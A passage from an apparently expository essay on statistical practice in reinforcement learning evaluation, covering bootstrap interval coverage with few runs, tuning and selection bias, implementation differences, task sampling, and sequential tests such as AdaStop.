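$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-\bar x)^2 = \frac{N-1}{N}\,s^2$$

Here $s^2$ is the usual estimate of the variance between runs, which divides by $N-1$ instead of $N$. The bootstrap leaves out this correction. For an average over $M$ tasks, its variance is therefore

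$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{boot}} = \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{N-1}{N}\cdot\frac{s_m^2}{N} = \frac{N-1}{N}\left(\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{s_m^2}{N}\right)$$

The expression in brackets is the correct estimate, and the factor in front of it depends on the number of runs per task, not the number of tasks. Adding tasks makes the bootstrap's variance more stable, but with three runs per task it settles at two thirds of the correct value.

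Hesterberg (2015), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, warns that percentile intervals are less accurate than t-intervals for small samples. In a longer version of the article, Hesterberg (2014) explains that with stratified sampling this inaccuracy depends on the size of each stratum, not on the combined sample. In his example, a British government survey of welfare fraud with two people in each stratum, bootstrapped standard errors would have been too small by a factor of $\sqrt{1/2}$, however many strata there were.

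If the aggregate score is roughly normally distributed and there are many tasks, the coverage of a nominal 95% interval is

$$\text{coverage} \approx P\left(|Z| < 1.96\sqrt{\tfrac{N-1}{N}}\right)$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. With three runs, the right-hand side of the inequality is 1.60 and the coverage is 89%.

On a single task, the bootstrap's multiplier of about 1.96 also falls short of the t-interval's, so the ratio of the two widths is

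$$\frac{1.96}{t_{N-1}}\sqrt{\frac{N-1}{N}}$$

| Runs per task | Coverage, mean over many tasks | Coverage, single task | Width relative to a t-interval, single task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 89% | 75% | 0.37 |
| 5 | 92% | 85% | 0.63 |
| 10 | 94% | 90% | 0.82 |
| 20 | 94% | 93% | 0.91 |
| 30 | 95% | 94% | 0.94 |

These numbers are calculated for bell-shaped scores, not measured. The single-task coverage for 5, 10 and 20 runs agrees with Hesterberg's table, which gives miss rates of 7.7%, 4.8% and 3.6% on each side. It is also consistent with Colas and colleagues' finding that a bootstrap test gives too many false positives with few runs. The many-task column fits the Atari test, where three runs were too few and ten were enough.

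*Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* reports stratified bootstrap intervals from three runs on each of 56 Atari games. By this calculation, its 95% intervals for the mean miss the true score about one time in nine instead of one in twenty, and using 50,000 resamples doesn't correct this. The true miss rate is probably higher, because a few games with very high normalised scores can account for most of the variance of the mean. If one game accounted for half of it, coverage would be about 85%, and if one game accounted for nearly all of it, coverage would fall to the single-task figure of 75%. The IQM is less affected by these games because it drops the highest quarter of the scores.

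The shortfall with many tasks is easy to correct. Multiplying the distance from the estimate to each end of the interval by $\sqrt{N/(N-1)}$ widens the interval by 22% for three runs, 12% for five and 5% for ten. Survey statisticians have another solution, which is to draw one score fewer than each stratum contains when resampling. *Small area estimation using incomplete auxiliary information* (2026) uses this method, the Rao-Wu-Yue bootstrap, for samples of businesses grouped by activity and size.

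For example, suppose three runs on a task score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. Their variance $s^2$ is 0.13, so the variance of their mean should be 0.13/3, or 0.043. The ordinary bootstrap, which draws three scores each time, gives 0.029. Drawing two scores instead gives 0.043.

For a single task with three to ten runs, a t-interval is safer than a bootstrap interval. Textbook advice does not always distinguish this case from comparisons across many tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the formula for a t-interval and then describes bootstrap intervals as "often more robust", especially for aggregates across tasks.

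### Why the two tests disagree

The missing factor of $(N-1)/N$ can't explain the failures in *Position*. With ten runs, correcting for it would widen the intervals by only 5%, and dividing the error rate by 112 instead of eight had already widened them by about 28%. If scores were normally distributed and the 14 tasks were equally noisy, at least one of the eight intervals would miss the true score in only about 1% of experiments with ten runs.

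Uneven noise raises that number, but not enough. If a single task supplied all the noise, the failure rate would be about 7% with ten runs and less than 2% with 25. With equal weights, the intervals still missed the 5% target at 25 runs. The likeliest explanation is that the scores are far from bell-shaped, and several features of the experiment could make them so:

- **Random hyperparameters.** Each run draws its settings at random, as in Jordan and colleagues' 2020 study.
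- **Estimated reference points.** The paper divides each algorithm's score by the average score of a baseline algorithm, which is itself uncertain. If the baseline barely learns the task, the divisor is close to zero and the ratio becomes unstable. Atari's human and random reference scores are fixed numbers.
- **The mean.** Unlike the IQM, it includes every extreme score.

The ends of a 99.96% interval are also hard to estimate. With 10,000 resamples, the lower end is roughly the second lowest resampled aggregate, and a small sample gives little information about such extremes. Hesterberg recommends about 15,000 resamples to estimate the ends of a 95% interval accurately, and the same formula gives about 1.7 million for a 99.96% interval. Using too few resamples mainly makes the ends erratic and need not lower the average coverage.

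Confidence intervals for skewed data can require large samples to be accurate. Hesterberg simulated intervals for the mean of an exponential distribution, which has a long tail on one side. To keep the miss rate on each side between 2.25% and 2.75%, where 2.5% was intended, the percentile bootstrap needed about 2,400 observations and the ordinary t-interval about 4,800. Both reinforcement learning tests used looser standards, but given this result, a minimum of 50 or 100 runs for skewed scores is unsurprising.

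Rare failures, like those that Patterson and colleagues saw on PuddleWorld, are an extreme case of skew. With a 5% failure rate on one task, 60% of ten-run experiments include no failures. If successful runs all score nearly the same, the interval in each of those experiments lies entirely above the true mean. Coverage therefore can't exceed about 40% for either a t-interval or a bootstrap. Nearly all the intervals that miss are too high, so they make the algorithm look better than it is.

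Pooling tasks reduces the problem. If the same 5% failure rate applied to all 26 games of a suite, three runs per game would include about four failures on average. By a rough calculation, about 86% of bootstrap intervals for the mean would then contain the true value, close to the 89% for scores without rare failures.

The two results are compatible because the tests differed. The Atari test counted one algorithm's interval at a time, for a tuned algorithm with fixed reference scores, and its clearest results are for the median and the IQM. *Position* required all eight intervals to contain their true scores at once, for the mean scores of untuned algorithms relative to one another. Neither paper tested the other's conditions, so it is unclear how much each difference contributes to the gap in results. Papers that report an IQM over a large suite are closer to the Atari test, and papers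 that rank many algorithms by their means are closer to *Position*.

### When the first three runs agree

Tomilin and colleagues examined how intervals changed as they added runs. They trained eight algorithms 20 times on each of the eight easiest-level tasks in CRAX, for 1,280 runs in total. They report interval widths averaged over the algorithms and over two measures, reward and the cost of breaking safety rules.

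On two tasks, Reacher Reach (a robot arm must touch a target) and Point Push (an agent pushes a block to a goal), the first three runs happened to agree and so gave narrower intervals than all 20. If scores follow a bell curve, a t-interval from 20 runs is usually about a fifth as wide as one from three, and the chance that the three-run interval is narrower is only about 3.5% for one algorithm and one measure. The published widths average many intervals, so a single lucky set of three runs probably can't explain why the three-run intervals were narrower. A few very different scores among the later runs are a better explanation.

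In the same study, the interval's half-width with ten runs was still around 30% of the mean on Point Push, Spider Lift and Walker Pathway, compared with about 5% on Point Goal and Point Circle. On the hardest tasks it stayed near 30% even with 20 runs, which Tomilin and colleagues attribute to agents that occasionally fail to learn anything useful.

The study measured the width of intervals but not their coverage, because even 20 runs do not establish the true score. It still shows that a few runs can happen to agree on a score far from the true one, which makes the interval both narrow and wrong, since its width and center come from the same runs. Average coverage figures hide this danger, and a researcher cannot tell such a case from a task on which the algorithm really is consistent.

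*How Much, Then Where* (2026), on training language-model agents for tasks with many steps, compares a new method with a baseline in three environments and relies on agreement among three seeds. Its bootstrap resamples the seeds, then the test items within each seed. The 95% interval for the difference excludes zero in all three environments, but the paper acknowledges that with three seeds the bootstrap distribution is discrete and the coverage only approximate.

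With only three seeds, the least favorable one largely determines the lower end of the interval. The interval will therefore usually exclude zero when the new method wins on all three seeds. A method no better than the baseline would win on all three one time in eight. The paper presents as its strongest evidence that the new method won all nine comparisons, one for each pairing of seed and environment. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of this without a true difference is 1 in 512.

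### Choosing an interval by the number of runs

For an aggregate over 20 or more tasks with three or five runs each, a stratified bootstrap interval for the IQM is usable if the researcher corrects its width. Setting a higher confidence level in the software, as Agarwal and colleagues suggest, has the same effect as widening the interval by hand. The calculation above gives a nominal level of 98.4% for three runs and 97.2% for five. For ten runs it gives 96.1%, so the correction hardly matters.

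Intervals from small task suites need more caution. With six equally noisy tasks and three runs each, the uncorrected interval contains the true mean about 87% of the time and the corrected one about 93%. A t-interval would reach the claimed coverage if the scores were normally distributed.

With three runs on one task, a percentile bootstrap interval can't be relied on to contain the true score at any confidence level, because it never extends beyond the lowest and highest of the three scores. A t-interval contains the true score at the stated rate if the scores are normally distributed, but it is often too wide to be informative.

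Hesterberg found that another method, the bootstrap-t, was the most accurate for skewed data. For each resample it computes

$$t^* = \frac{\bar x^* - \bar x}{s^*/\sqrt{N}}$$

where $\bar x^*$ and $s^*$ are the mean and standard deviation of the resample. The percentiles of $t^*$ then replace the multiplier from the t-table, which lets the interval extend further on the side with the long tail. This fails with three runs, because one resample in nine draws the same score three times and has a standard deviation of zero. With five runs this happens once in 625 resamples, and with ten almost never.

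Hesterberg also describes an expanded percentile interval, which corrects for both causes of narrowness by using more extreme percentiles. A 95% interval uses the 0.1th and 99.9th percentiles for five runs, the 0.86th and 99.14th for ten, and the 1.59th and 98.41st for twenty. This greatly improves coverage on bell-shaped data, but coverage is still poor with five runs.

With 20 to 30 runs on a task, the t-interval and the percentile bootstrap interval are similar, and both are reasonable unless the scores are strongly skewed or some runs fail. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* uses percentile intervals with 50 runs per variant. With that many runs, a percentile interval is only about 3% narrower than a t-interval.

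A ranking of several algorithms relies on every interval containing its algorithm's true score. If eight independent intervals each have 89% coverage, as with three runs per task, all eight contain the true scores in only 39% of experiments. The usual remedy is a Bonferroni correction, but the results in *Position* suggest that the corrected intervals need 50 to 100 runs per task when scores are as irregular as those of its untuned algorithms.

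## What an interval over runs leaves out

Even an interval with perfect coverage shows only how much a result would change if researchers trained the same code again with the same settings, tasks, training length, and scoring method. Readers usually take "A outperforms B" to mean more than that. If one of these choices favors A, extra runs only narrow the interval around a misleading number.

### How researchers score a run

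CURL, one of the algorithms in the Atari 100k study, appeared to beat an older algorithm, DER. The usual score for a run is the agent's average return at the end of training, but the CURL paper reported the best of ten evaluations during training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, its scores were far above those published for CURL. Under the usual protocol, their 100 runs per game strongly suggest that DER is the better algorithm. The CURL paper used 20 runs per game, more than almost any other paper on the benchmark, so a shortage of runs did not cause the error. However, Agarwal and colleagues wrote their own version of DER and changed one of its settings, so it was not exactly the published algorithm.

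The highest of several noisy measurements is, on average, above the true value. If an agent's ability stayed constant and its ten evaluations differed only by independent, bell-shaped noise, the highest would be about 1.5 noise standard deviations above the agent's true level on average. Under this protocol, an agent also keeps its peak score even if its performance later declines.

SUNRISE, another Atari 100k method, reported the best of eight hyperparameter settings on each game, with three runs per setting. Suppose that the settings do nothing, so every run comes from the same bell-shaped distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The average of three runs has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{3}$, or $0.58\,\sigma$. The highest of eight independent averages lies, on average, 1.42 standard errors above the true mean, so the expected inflation is

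$$1.42 \times \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{3}} \approx 0.82\,\sigma$$

Averaging over games does not remove this inflation, because every game's score is biased upward. Over 26 equally noisy games, the mean score would be about $0.82\,\sigma$ too high. A stratified bootstrap interval from the winning runs would extend only about $0.2\,\sigma$ on either side of that mean, so it would almost never contain the true score.

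The inflation grows with the number of settings and shrinks with the number of runs per setting. In units of $\sigma$, it is:

| Equivalent settings tried | 3 runs each | 5 runs each | 10 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 1.30 | 1.01 | 0.71 |

Agarwal and colleagues tested the effect by applying SUNRISE's protocol to DER with a hyperparameter that changed nothing. The protocol alone accounted for much, though not necessarily all, of SUNRISE's published improvement over DER.

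Agarwal and colleagues argue that training several agents and keeping the best one is a different algorithm, and that measuring its performance takes several repetitions of the whole procedure. This answers a possible defence of best-of-several scores, that a user would also train several agents and keep the best. The procedure also uses more data: eight settings with three runs each take 2.4 million steps per game, on a benchmark meant to test what an agent can learn from 100,000 steps.

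Smaller differences in scoring matter too. The code for DrQ, another algorithm in the study, made the agent act randomly 5% of the time during testing, compared with 0.1% in the standard protocol. Agarwal and colleagues had to treat the version with standard settings as a separate algorithm.

### Unequal tuning

Researchers can avoid selection bias by choosing settings on one group of runs and reporting results from new runs. Patterson and colleagues call this two-stage tuning. For example, once SUNRISE's 24 runs per game had been used to choose a setting, ten new runs of that setting would have given an unbiased estimate of its performance.

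The method discards the runs from the first stage, and a noisy first stage may pick a setting that isn't the best. The final interval then describes the chosen setting accurately but ignores the uncertainty in the choice.

Patterson and colleagues therefore suggest resampling the runs of every setting, taking the highest average, and repeating this many times. As they describe it, this doesn't remove the selection bias, because the same resampled runs both choose the setting and score it. With eight equivalent settings and ten runs each, it would overstate performance by about $0.6\,\sigma$, more than the $0.45\,\sigma$ from taking the best average of the original runs. Scoring the chosen setting only on runs that the resample left out would avoid this bias.

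Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, compared how tuned agents perform on the seeds used for tuning and on new seeds. They tuned PPO on Acrobot, a task in which an agent swings up a two-part pendulum, with a total budget of ten full training runs. With one tuning seed, the settings chosen by a search tool called DEHB had an average score of 71 on that seed and 341 on ten new seeds, where lower is better. Random search scored slightly worse on the tuning seed (78) but much better on new seeds (137). With three tuning seeds, random search scored 88 on those seeds and 99 on new ones.

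A paper that tests its own method on the tuning seeds but the baseline on new ones gives its method an advantage. Eimer and colleagues recommend using separate seeds for tuning and testing, and giving every method, including the baselines, the same tuning budget and search space.

Algorithms rarely get equal tuning budgets by default, because researchers spend months adjusting their own algorithm and often run the baseline with settings chosen for another task. Patterson and colleagues show an example on Lunar Lander, where a new agent seemed much better than DQN until they retuned DQN for that task. They suggest trying at least the same number of hyperparameter combinations for each algorithm. If one algorithm has a single hyperparameter and another has two, the first could get six values and the second three values of one combined with two of the other.

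*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* shows that tuning can change a ranking of algorithms. The study covers ten algorithms that learn from recorded data, with up to 200 settings for each algorithm on each dataset. On 49 datasets, IQL scored below BCQ with the settings from the original papers and above it after tuning. Scores varied more between settings than between seeds in 92% of the 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset.

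That figure includes poor settings that nobody would publish. Among the best quarter of settings, the two kinds of variation were about equal. On continuous-control tasks, most of the improvement in scores came in the first 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle, so a researcher can find good settings for every algorithm and still not know which is best.

Some algorithms also depend on tuning more than others. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, define an algorithm's sensitivity as the score it gets with the best setting for each task, minus the score it gets with the best single setting for all tasks:

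$$\Phi = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\max_h \Gamma(m,h) \;-\; \max_h \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Gamma(m,h)$$

Here $\Gamma(m,h)$ is the normalised score on task $m$ with setting $h$. Suppose one setting scores 0.9 and 0.3 on two tasks, and another scores 0.5 and 0.8. Tuning for each task gives an average of 0.85, while the better single setting gives 0.65. The sensitivity is the difference, 0.20. In over 4.3 million runs of PPO and its variants on simulated robots, the kinds of normalisation that improved PPO's tuned score also made PPO more sensitive to its settings. Some published gains may therefore depend on how much tuning a researcher can do.

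Tuning one setting for all tasks is also more repeatable than tuning for each task separately. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) repeated both many times. Tuning for each task selected a wide range of learning rates, and the range was much narrower with one setting for all tasks.

### Different code for the same algorithm

Henderson and colleagues compared public implementations of TRPO and DDPG and found that implementations of the same algorithm performed very differently because of details that papers often leave out. An implementation can even omit whole components. For example, Agarwal and colleagues' re-analysis of published Atari results included the Dopamine library's version of Rainbow, which lacks three parts of the original algorithm.

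Patterson and colleagues tried to reproduce one published result, the comparison of SAC with DDPG on Half-Cheetah. The original experiment used five runs. They did 30, following the procedure described in the paper, and SAC's average was lower than the published one. In the public code, the agent acts at random for its first 10,000 steps, which the paper did not mention. When they added this, the average closely matched the published result, although the runs still varied more. Keeping only the best five of the 30 seeds gave the closest match, but this doesn't prove that the original researchers selected seeds.

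The baseline, DDPG, also had problems. Patterson and colleagues found a possible bug in how one of the programs connecting the algorithm to the task handled episodes that reached their time limit, which may have put DDPG at a disadvantage. They then gave DDPG published settings tuned for the task and a different kind of exploration noise. When neither algorithm used the random first phase, DDPG was competitive with SAC and probably better. An interval computed from the original five runs could not have revealed these problems, because every run used the same code and settings.

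Researchers sometimes mix implementations within one paper. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* describes a study that used one version of SAC for single-agent experiments and another for multi-agent experiments. The two sets of results differed only slightly, so switching the implementation could easily have reversed the conclusion. Reusing existing code is safest when the new method is a small change to it, because the new method and the baseline then share the same hidden implementation details.

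### Fixed tasks or sampled tasks

Because the stratified bootstrap keeps the set of tasks fixed, its interval applies to those tasks only. Suppose a new algorithm leads a baseline by 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2 on four tasks, for an average lead of 0.2. Each algorithm has three runs per task and a run-to-run standard deviation of 0.1. The standard error of the average lead is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.1^2}{4 \times 3}} \approx 0.04$$

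The 95% interval is about 0.12 to 0.28, which excludes zero.

Resampling the tasks as well means drawing four leads with replacement from the four observed, which gives 256 equally likely draws. Some contain the task with the negative lead three or four times, and others leave it out. The middle 95% of the averages run from −0.08 to 0.48, even before adding the variation between runs. A t-interval, which is more cautious with only four tasks, runs from −0.34 to 0.74. The algorithm is clearly better on average over these four tasks, but the data don't show that it would be better on average over other tasks of the same kind.

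More runs would not settle the second question. If $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true lead between tasks, the variance of the average lead over $M$ tasks with $N$ runs each is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{M} + \frac{2\sigma^2}{MN}$$

The first term depends only on the number of tasks. Agarwal and colleagues resampled both tasks and runs for 55 Atari games and got much wider intervals than when they resampled only runs. They suggest resampling both when an algorithm has only one or two runs per task.

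Resampling tasks treats the benchmark as a random sample from a larger population of tasks, but researchers usually pick benchmark tasks by hand. D'Oro and colleagues keep the apps in their benchmark fixed for this reason.

Papers on language-model agents base their error bars on different sources of variation, so the error bars are not comparable. *RRSI* (2026), which uses an automated search to improve the software around a language model, resamples the tasks. It also runs the whole search twice. The two runs differed by at most 1.8 points on any benchmark, well within the intervals from resampling tasks, but two runs are too few to measure run-to-run variation precisely. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) keeps its 89 command-line tasks fixed and resamples 16 attempts at each, so its standard errors reflect variation between attempts but not between tasks or training runs.

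The choice of tasks can change the winner. *JumpStart* drew thousands of random subsets from its 57 continuous-control datasets, reusing existing scores without retraining. The winner differed from the full-set winner 25% of the time with 10 datasets and 15% of the time with 20. Benchmarks of 10 to 12 datasets are common in published work, and by searching the subsets, *JumpStart* found benchmarks of that size that favored each of three different algorithms by a clear margin.

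Rankings also often differed between datasets from different sources, such as human demonstrations, scripted controllers and trained agents. On average, about 58% of algorithm pairs had the same order in two sources, compared with 50% expected by chance and about 63% for random groups of datasets of the same sizes.

### How long the agents train

The best algorithm on a short benchmark such as Atari 100k may not be the best after longer training, and vice versa. Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, argues that researchers wrongly assumed that the best algorithms at 200 million frames would also be the strongest baselines at 100,000 steps. These researchers compared new methods with descendants of Rainbow and left out dueling, a simpler algorithm from 2016.

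Korkmaz trained both kinds of algorithm on Atari 100k. Dueling had a median human-normalised score of 0.230, compared with 0.094 for C51, 0.082 for QR-DQN and 0.053 for IQN, three algorithms that do better with long training. The paper on DrQ, which extends dueling, reported a median 82% higher than DER's, but that median was only 11% higher than dueling's.

Dueling's lead over the others in median score is many standard errors wide, but the reversal does not hold on the mean, where C51 scored 0.311 and dueling 0.292. Korkmaz also gave all the baselines the settings from the DrQ paper. Since DrQ is built on dueling, those settings may suit dueling better than the other algorithms, and some of its lead could come from tuning.

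Theory gives a reason to expect reversals. Regret is the total reward an agent loses, compared with the best possible behavior, while it learns. In a simplified setting where values are a linear function of $d$ features, the lowest achievable worst-case regret after $K$ episodes grows roughly as

$$d\sqrt{K} + \sqrt{d}\,\mathcal{I}K$$

where $\mathcal{I}$ measures how badly the features fit the problem. A larger model takes longer to learn but fits better. Compare a small model, with $d = 10$ and $\mathcal{I} = 0.1$, and a large one, with $d = 100$ and $\mathcal{I} = 0.001$. After 1,000 episodes, the formula gives about 630 for the small model and 3,170 for the large one. After a million episodes, it gives about 326,000 and 110,000, so the large model is now ahead. Korkmaz proves that such reversals can occur in this setting, but the proof does not predict when they happen for neural networks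 on Atari.

Patterson and colleagues also note that shortening Atari training dramatically changes the ranking of algorithms. They find it unclear whether the short benchmark measures something interesting or just favors agents that learn more aggressively. Long computing times still push researchers towards short training. *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning* (2024) reports that a run took two to four hours at 100,000 steps and one to two days at 40 million frames, a fifth of the standard length.

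### What a careful claim should state

An interval can't account for choices that never varied in the experiment, and Agarwal and colleagues can fairly reply that they never meant theirs to. They state that their method evaluates performance after tuning, and they distinguish uncertainty about results from missing information about how researchers obtained them. They also warn against comparing methods scored under different protocols.

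Researchers can include some of these choices in the interval, though this may require many more runs. Jordan and colleagues included settings by drawing them at random for every run. Repeating a tuning search 100 times, with eight settings and three runs per setting, would show how much the tuned result varies, but it would take 2,400 runs per game. Resampling tasks requires no extra runs. None of these methods can detect a bug in the baseline's code or a baseline that nobody tuned.

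Researchers have to state the rest in the claim itself. A careful claim might read: "After 100,000 steps on these 26 games, A's IQM was 0.05 higher than B's, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.09 over ten new runs per game. We scored each run by its average return over 100 episodes after training. Both algorithms share one codebase and got 30 tuning runs per game on separate seeds." This names the tasks and the training length, so readers know the claim does not extend to other games or longer training. It also gives them what they need to repeat the comparison.

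If a researcher can't find out how a baseline's settings were chosen, Eimer and colleagues advise tuning it again. When an exactly fair comparison is impossible, Patterson and colleagues suggest putting the new method at a disadvantage, for example by giving it a smaller network. If the new method still performs better, its advantage under equal conditions is probably larger.

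## How far the number of runs can be cut

Many research groups cannot afford the ten new runs per game in the example above. They can use fewer by stopping as soon as the results are clear, or by designing the experiment so that each run provides more information. Both approaches have simple arithmetic limits, which matter most in language-model training, where a single run can use up the budget.

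### Why repeated testing produces false positives

Suppose researchers train two algorithms five times each and find no significant difference. They add five runs to each, test again, and continue up to 30 runs, stopping at the first p-value below 0.05. If the algorithms are identical, each test has a 5% chance of a false positive. The tests share data, so their errors overlap, but each added test still raises the overall chance of a false positive. For normally distributed scores, that chance is about 8% with two tests and about 15% with all six.

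Checking more often makes this worse. *AV-AIVAT* (2026), a paper on evaluating agents that play games with hidden information, simulated 2,000 evaluations in which the true effect was zero. Checking an ordinary confidence interval continuously and stopping the first time it looked favorable led to a false claim of an effect in 61% of them. Half of these claims came within 59 hands of play.

### How AdaStop works

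AdaStop, the test that Mathieu and colleagues propose, allows a test after every batch because each test uses a stricter threshold. Researchers choose the number of runs per batch $N$, the maximum number of batches $K$, and the overall error rate $\alpha$. For two agents, the procedure is then:

1. Train each agent $N$ times and add the scores to those from earlier batches.
2. Compute the absolute difference between the two agents' total scores.
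3. Shuffle the agent labels within each batch, in every possible way or in 10,000 random ways, and compute the same difference for each shuffle.
4. Set the threshold so that at most a share $\alpha/K$ of the shuffles exceed it at this test, without having exceeded an earlier one.
5. If the real difference is above the threshold, declare that the agents differ and stop. Otherwise return to step 1, unless all $K$ batches are complete.

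After $k$ batches, the difference in step 2 is

$$T_k = \left|\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(\sum_{n=1}^{N} x_{n,i} - \sum_{n=1}^{N} y_{n,i}\right)\right|$$

where $x_{n,i}$ and $y_{n,i}$ are the two agents' scores in run $n$ of batch $i$. The allowances of $\alpha/K$ add up to $\alpha$, so the error rate over the whole experiment stays at or below 5%.

With $N = 5$, $K = 6$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, each test has a significance level of 0.83%. There are 252 ways to divide ten scores into two groups of five, which give 126 different absolute differences, each with a probability of 0.79%. Only the most extreme difference is significant, so AdaStop can stop after one batch only if every run of one agent beats every run of the other. Less extreme differences can be significant in later tests because the number of shuffles grows quickly, to about 32,000 after two batches.

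With more than two agents, AdaStop computes the difference for every pair and compares the largest with a threshold set from the largest difference in each shuffle. If the observed difference is above the threshold, AdaStop declares that pair different, removes it, and repeats the test on the remaining pairs with a new threshold. This step-down procedure is less strict than a Bonferroni correction. With four agents, Bonferroni would divide the 0.83% significance level among six pairs, leaving 0.14% for each, which no result from five runs per agent could meet.

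### What AdaStop can and can't settle

Mathieu and colleagues prove that AdaStop keeps the family-wise error rate at or below $\alpha$ for any number of runs, where a false positive means declaring a difference between two agents whose score distributions are identical. Researchers usually want to know whether the mean scores differ, and for means the guarantee holds only in the limit of very large batches.

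In their simulations, one agent's scores followed a bell curve and the other's had two peaks, but both had the same mean. With five batches of five runs, AdaStop wrongly reported a difference in up to about 10% of experiments when the two peaks were equally likely. When the second agent scored much higher than usual in one run out of ten, the error rate reached 20%. By symmetry, an agent that fails in one run out of ten would produce the same rate. They recommend allowing for at least 30 runs per agent in total, although many comparisons will stop earlier.

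They also measured AdaStop's power on the SAC and TD3 scores that Colas and colleagues had published:

| Batches × runs per batch | Maximum runs per algorithm | Power | Average runs used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 5 | 10 | 0.47 | 9.0 |
| 3 × 5 | 15 | 0.69 | 11.0 |
| 5 × 4 | 20 | 0.82 | 12.1 |
| 6 × 5 | 30 | 0.88 | 14.5 |
| 6 × 8 | 48 | 0.96 | 17.3 |

Mathieu and colleagues report that tests with a fixed number of runs need at least 15 runs per algorithm for a power of 0.8 on these scores. AdaStop reaches a power of 0.82 with an average of 12 runs, which saves about a fifth of the compute. But researchers must be prepared to do as many as 20, and capping the experiment at ten would lower the power to 0.47.

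In their main experiment, Mathieu and colleagues compared PPO, SAC, DDPG and TRPO on five MuJoCo tasks, with up to six batches of five runs. On Half-Cheetah, five runs each were enough to separate SAC from PPO. On Hopper, ten runs separated SAC from DDPG and TRPO, but 30 runs did not separate it from PPO. Yet the text describes SAC as ahead of every other agent on every task. The four agents came from four software libraries, so the results apply to those implementations and settings.

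Only the comparisons that found no difference used all 30 runs, so adaptive stopping saves the most compute when the gap between algorithms is large, and little or none when it is small. Mathieu and colleagues suggest an extra rule that stops early when two agents look alike. This rule cut the Walker2d experiment from 30 runs to ten. They have not yet proved an error guarantee for it, and ten runs are weak evidence that two algorithms perform equally well.

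AdaStop also handles only one task at a time, and the paper leaves the extension to a whole suite for later work. It gives a verdict but no confidence interval for the gap between algorithms. The gap observed at an early stop is too large on average, because only experiments with a large observed gap stop early.

### Sequential tests for robot policies

Robotics researchers face a similar problem when they compare trained policies, because every trial on a real robot takes time. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) describes a test for two policies whose trials either succeed or fail. The evaluator sets the false positive rate and the maximum number of trials in advance. After each pair of trials, the test either continues or stops with a decision. Among the rules that respect the error limit for every possible pair of equal success rates, the method looks for the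 one that minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[n_{\text{stop}} + c\,\beta\right]$$

where $n_{\text{stop}}$ is the number of trials used, $\beta$ is the probability of missing a real difference, and $c$ sets how costly a miss is compared with another trial.

Other methods have no fixed maximum. One family works like a bet against the null hypothesis. The evaluator starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets a fraction $\lambda$ of it on the new policy each time exactly one of the two policies succeeds:

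$$W_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t}(1 + \lambda d_i)$$

Here $d_i$ is 1 if the new policy won the pair and −1 if the old one did. If the policies are equally good, the bets are fair, so the money does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that $W_t$ ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$, no matter how often the evaluator checks the results. With $\alpha = 0.05$ the target is 20, and with $\lambda = 0.5$ reaching it takes eight straight wins, since $1.5^8 \approx 25.6$.

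*You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (2026), on automated improvement of robot policies, compared sequential tests with an ordinary test repeated at every check. It simulated a check after every 100 episodes, up to 1,200. When the new policy was no better than the old one, the ordinary test still promoted it 16% of the time, compared with 0.3% for a betting test and 0.7% for a related sequential test. When the new policy was better by 8 percentage points, the betting test detected the improvement 61% of the time and used 920 episodes on average. The related test detected it 86% of the time and used 700.

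Some sequential methods exceed their stated false-positive rate when there is little data. In the *AV-AIVAT* simulations, one method gave no false positives over 5,000 hands, but another, based on a large-sample approximation, had a false-positive rate of 10.4%. *AnyRank* (2026) points out that robotics papers typically rely on such approximations, even though they often run too few trials for them to be reliable. Its method ranks several policies with a guarantee that holds for small samples, and once it decides one comparison, it reassigns that comparison's error allowance to the others. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends policy comparison to scores that record more than success or failure.

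These tests reduce the number of trials needed, but not the number of training runs. They can show that one trained policy is better than another, but a second policy trained by the same method might perform differently. Researchers could apply the same mathematics with each training run as one trial, but eight straight wins would then require eight runs per algorithm.

### The smallest p-value that a few runs can give

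With three runs per algorithm, as in the comparison of GRPO and VC-PPO, an exact permutation test cannot give a two-sided p-value below 0.10. The minimum is higher for tests on paired runs. If two algorithms use the same seeds, researchers can subtract their scores seed by seed and apply a sign-flip test to the differences. Under the null hypothesis, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative, so the test computes the average difference for every combination of signs and counts how many averages are at least as large as the observed one.

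With five pairs there are 32 combinations of signs. Even if the new algorithm wins on every seed, the real combination and its reverse are equally extreme, so the p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. For $n$ runs per algorithm, the smallest possible p-values are

$$p_{\text{permutation}} = \frac{2}{\binom{2n}{n}}, \qquad p_{\text{sign-flip}} = \frac{2}{2^n}$$

| Runs per algorithm | Permutation test (separate seeds) | Sign-flip test (shared seeds) |
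|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.029 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.031 |
| 7 | 0.0006 | 0.016 |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 0.002 |

A two-sided sign-flip test at the 0.05 level therefore needs at least six seeds, while a permutation test needs four runs per algorithm.

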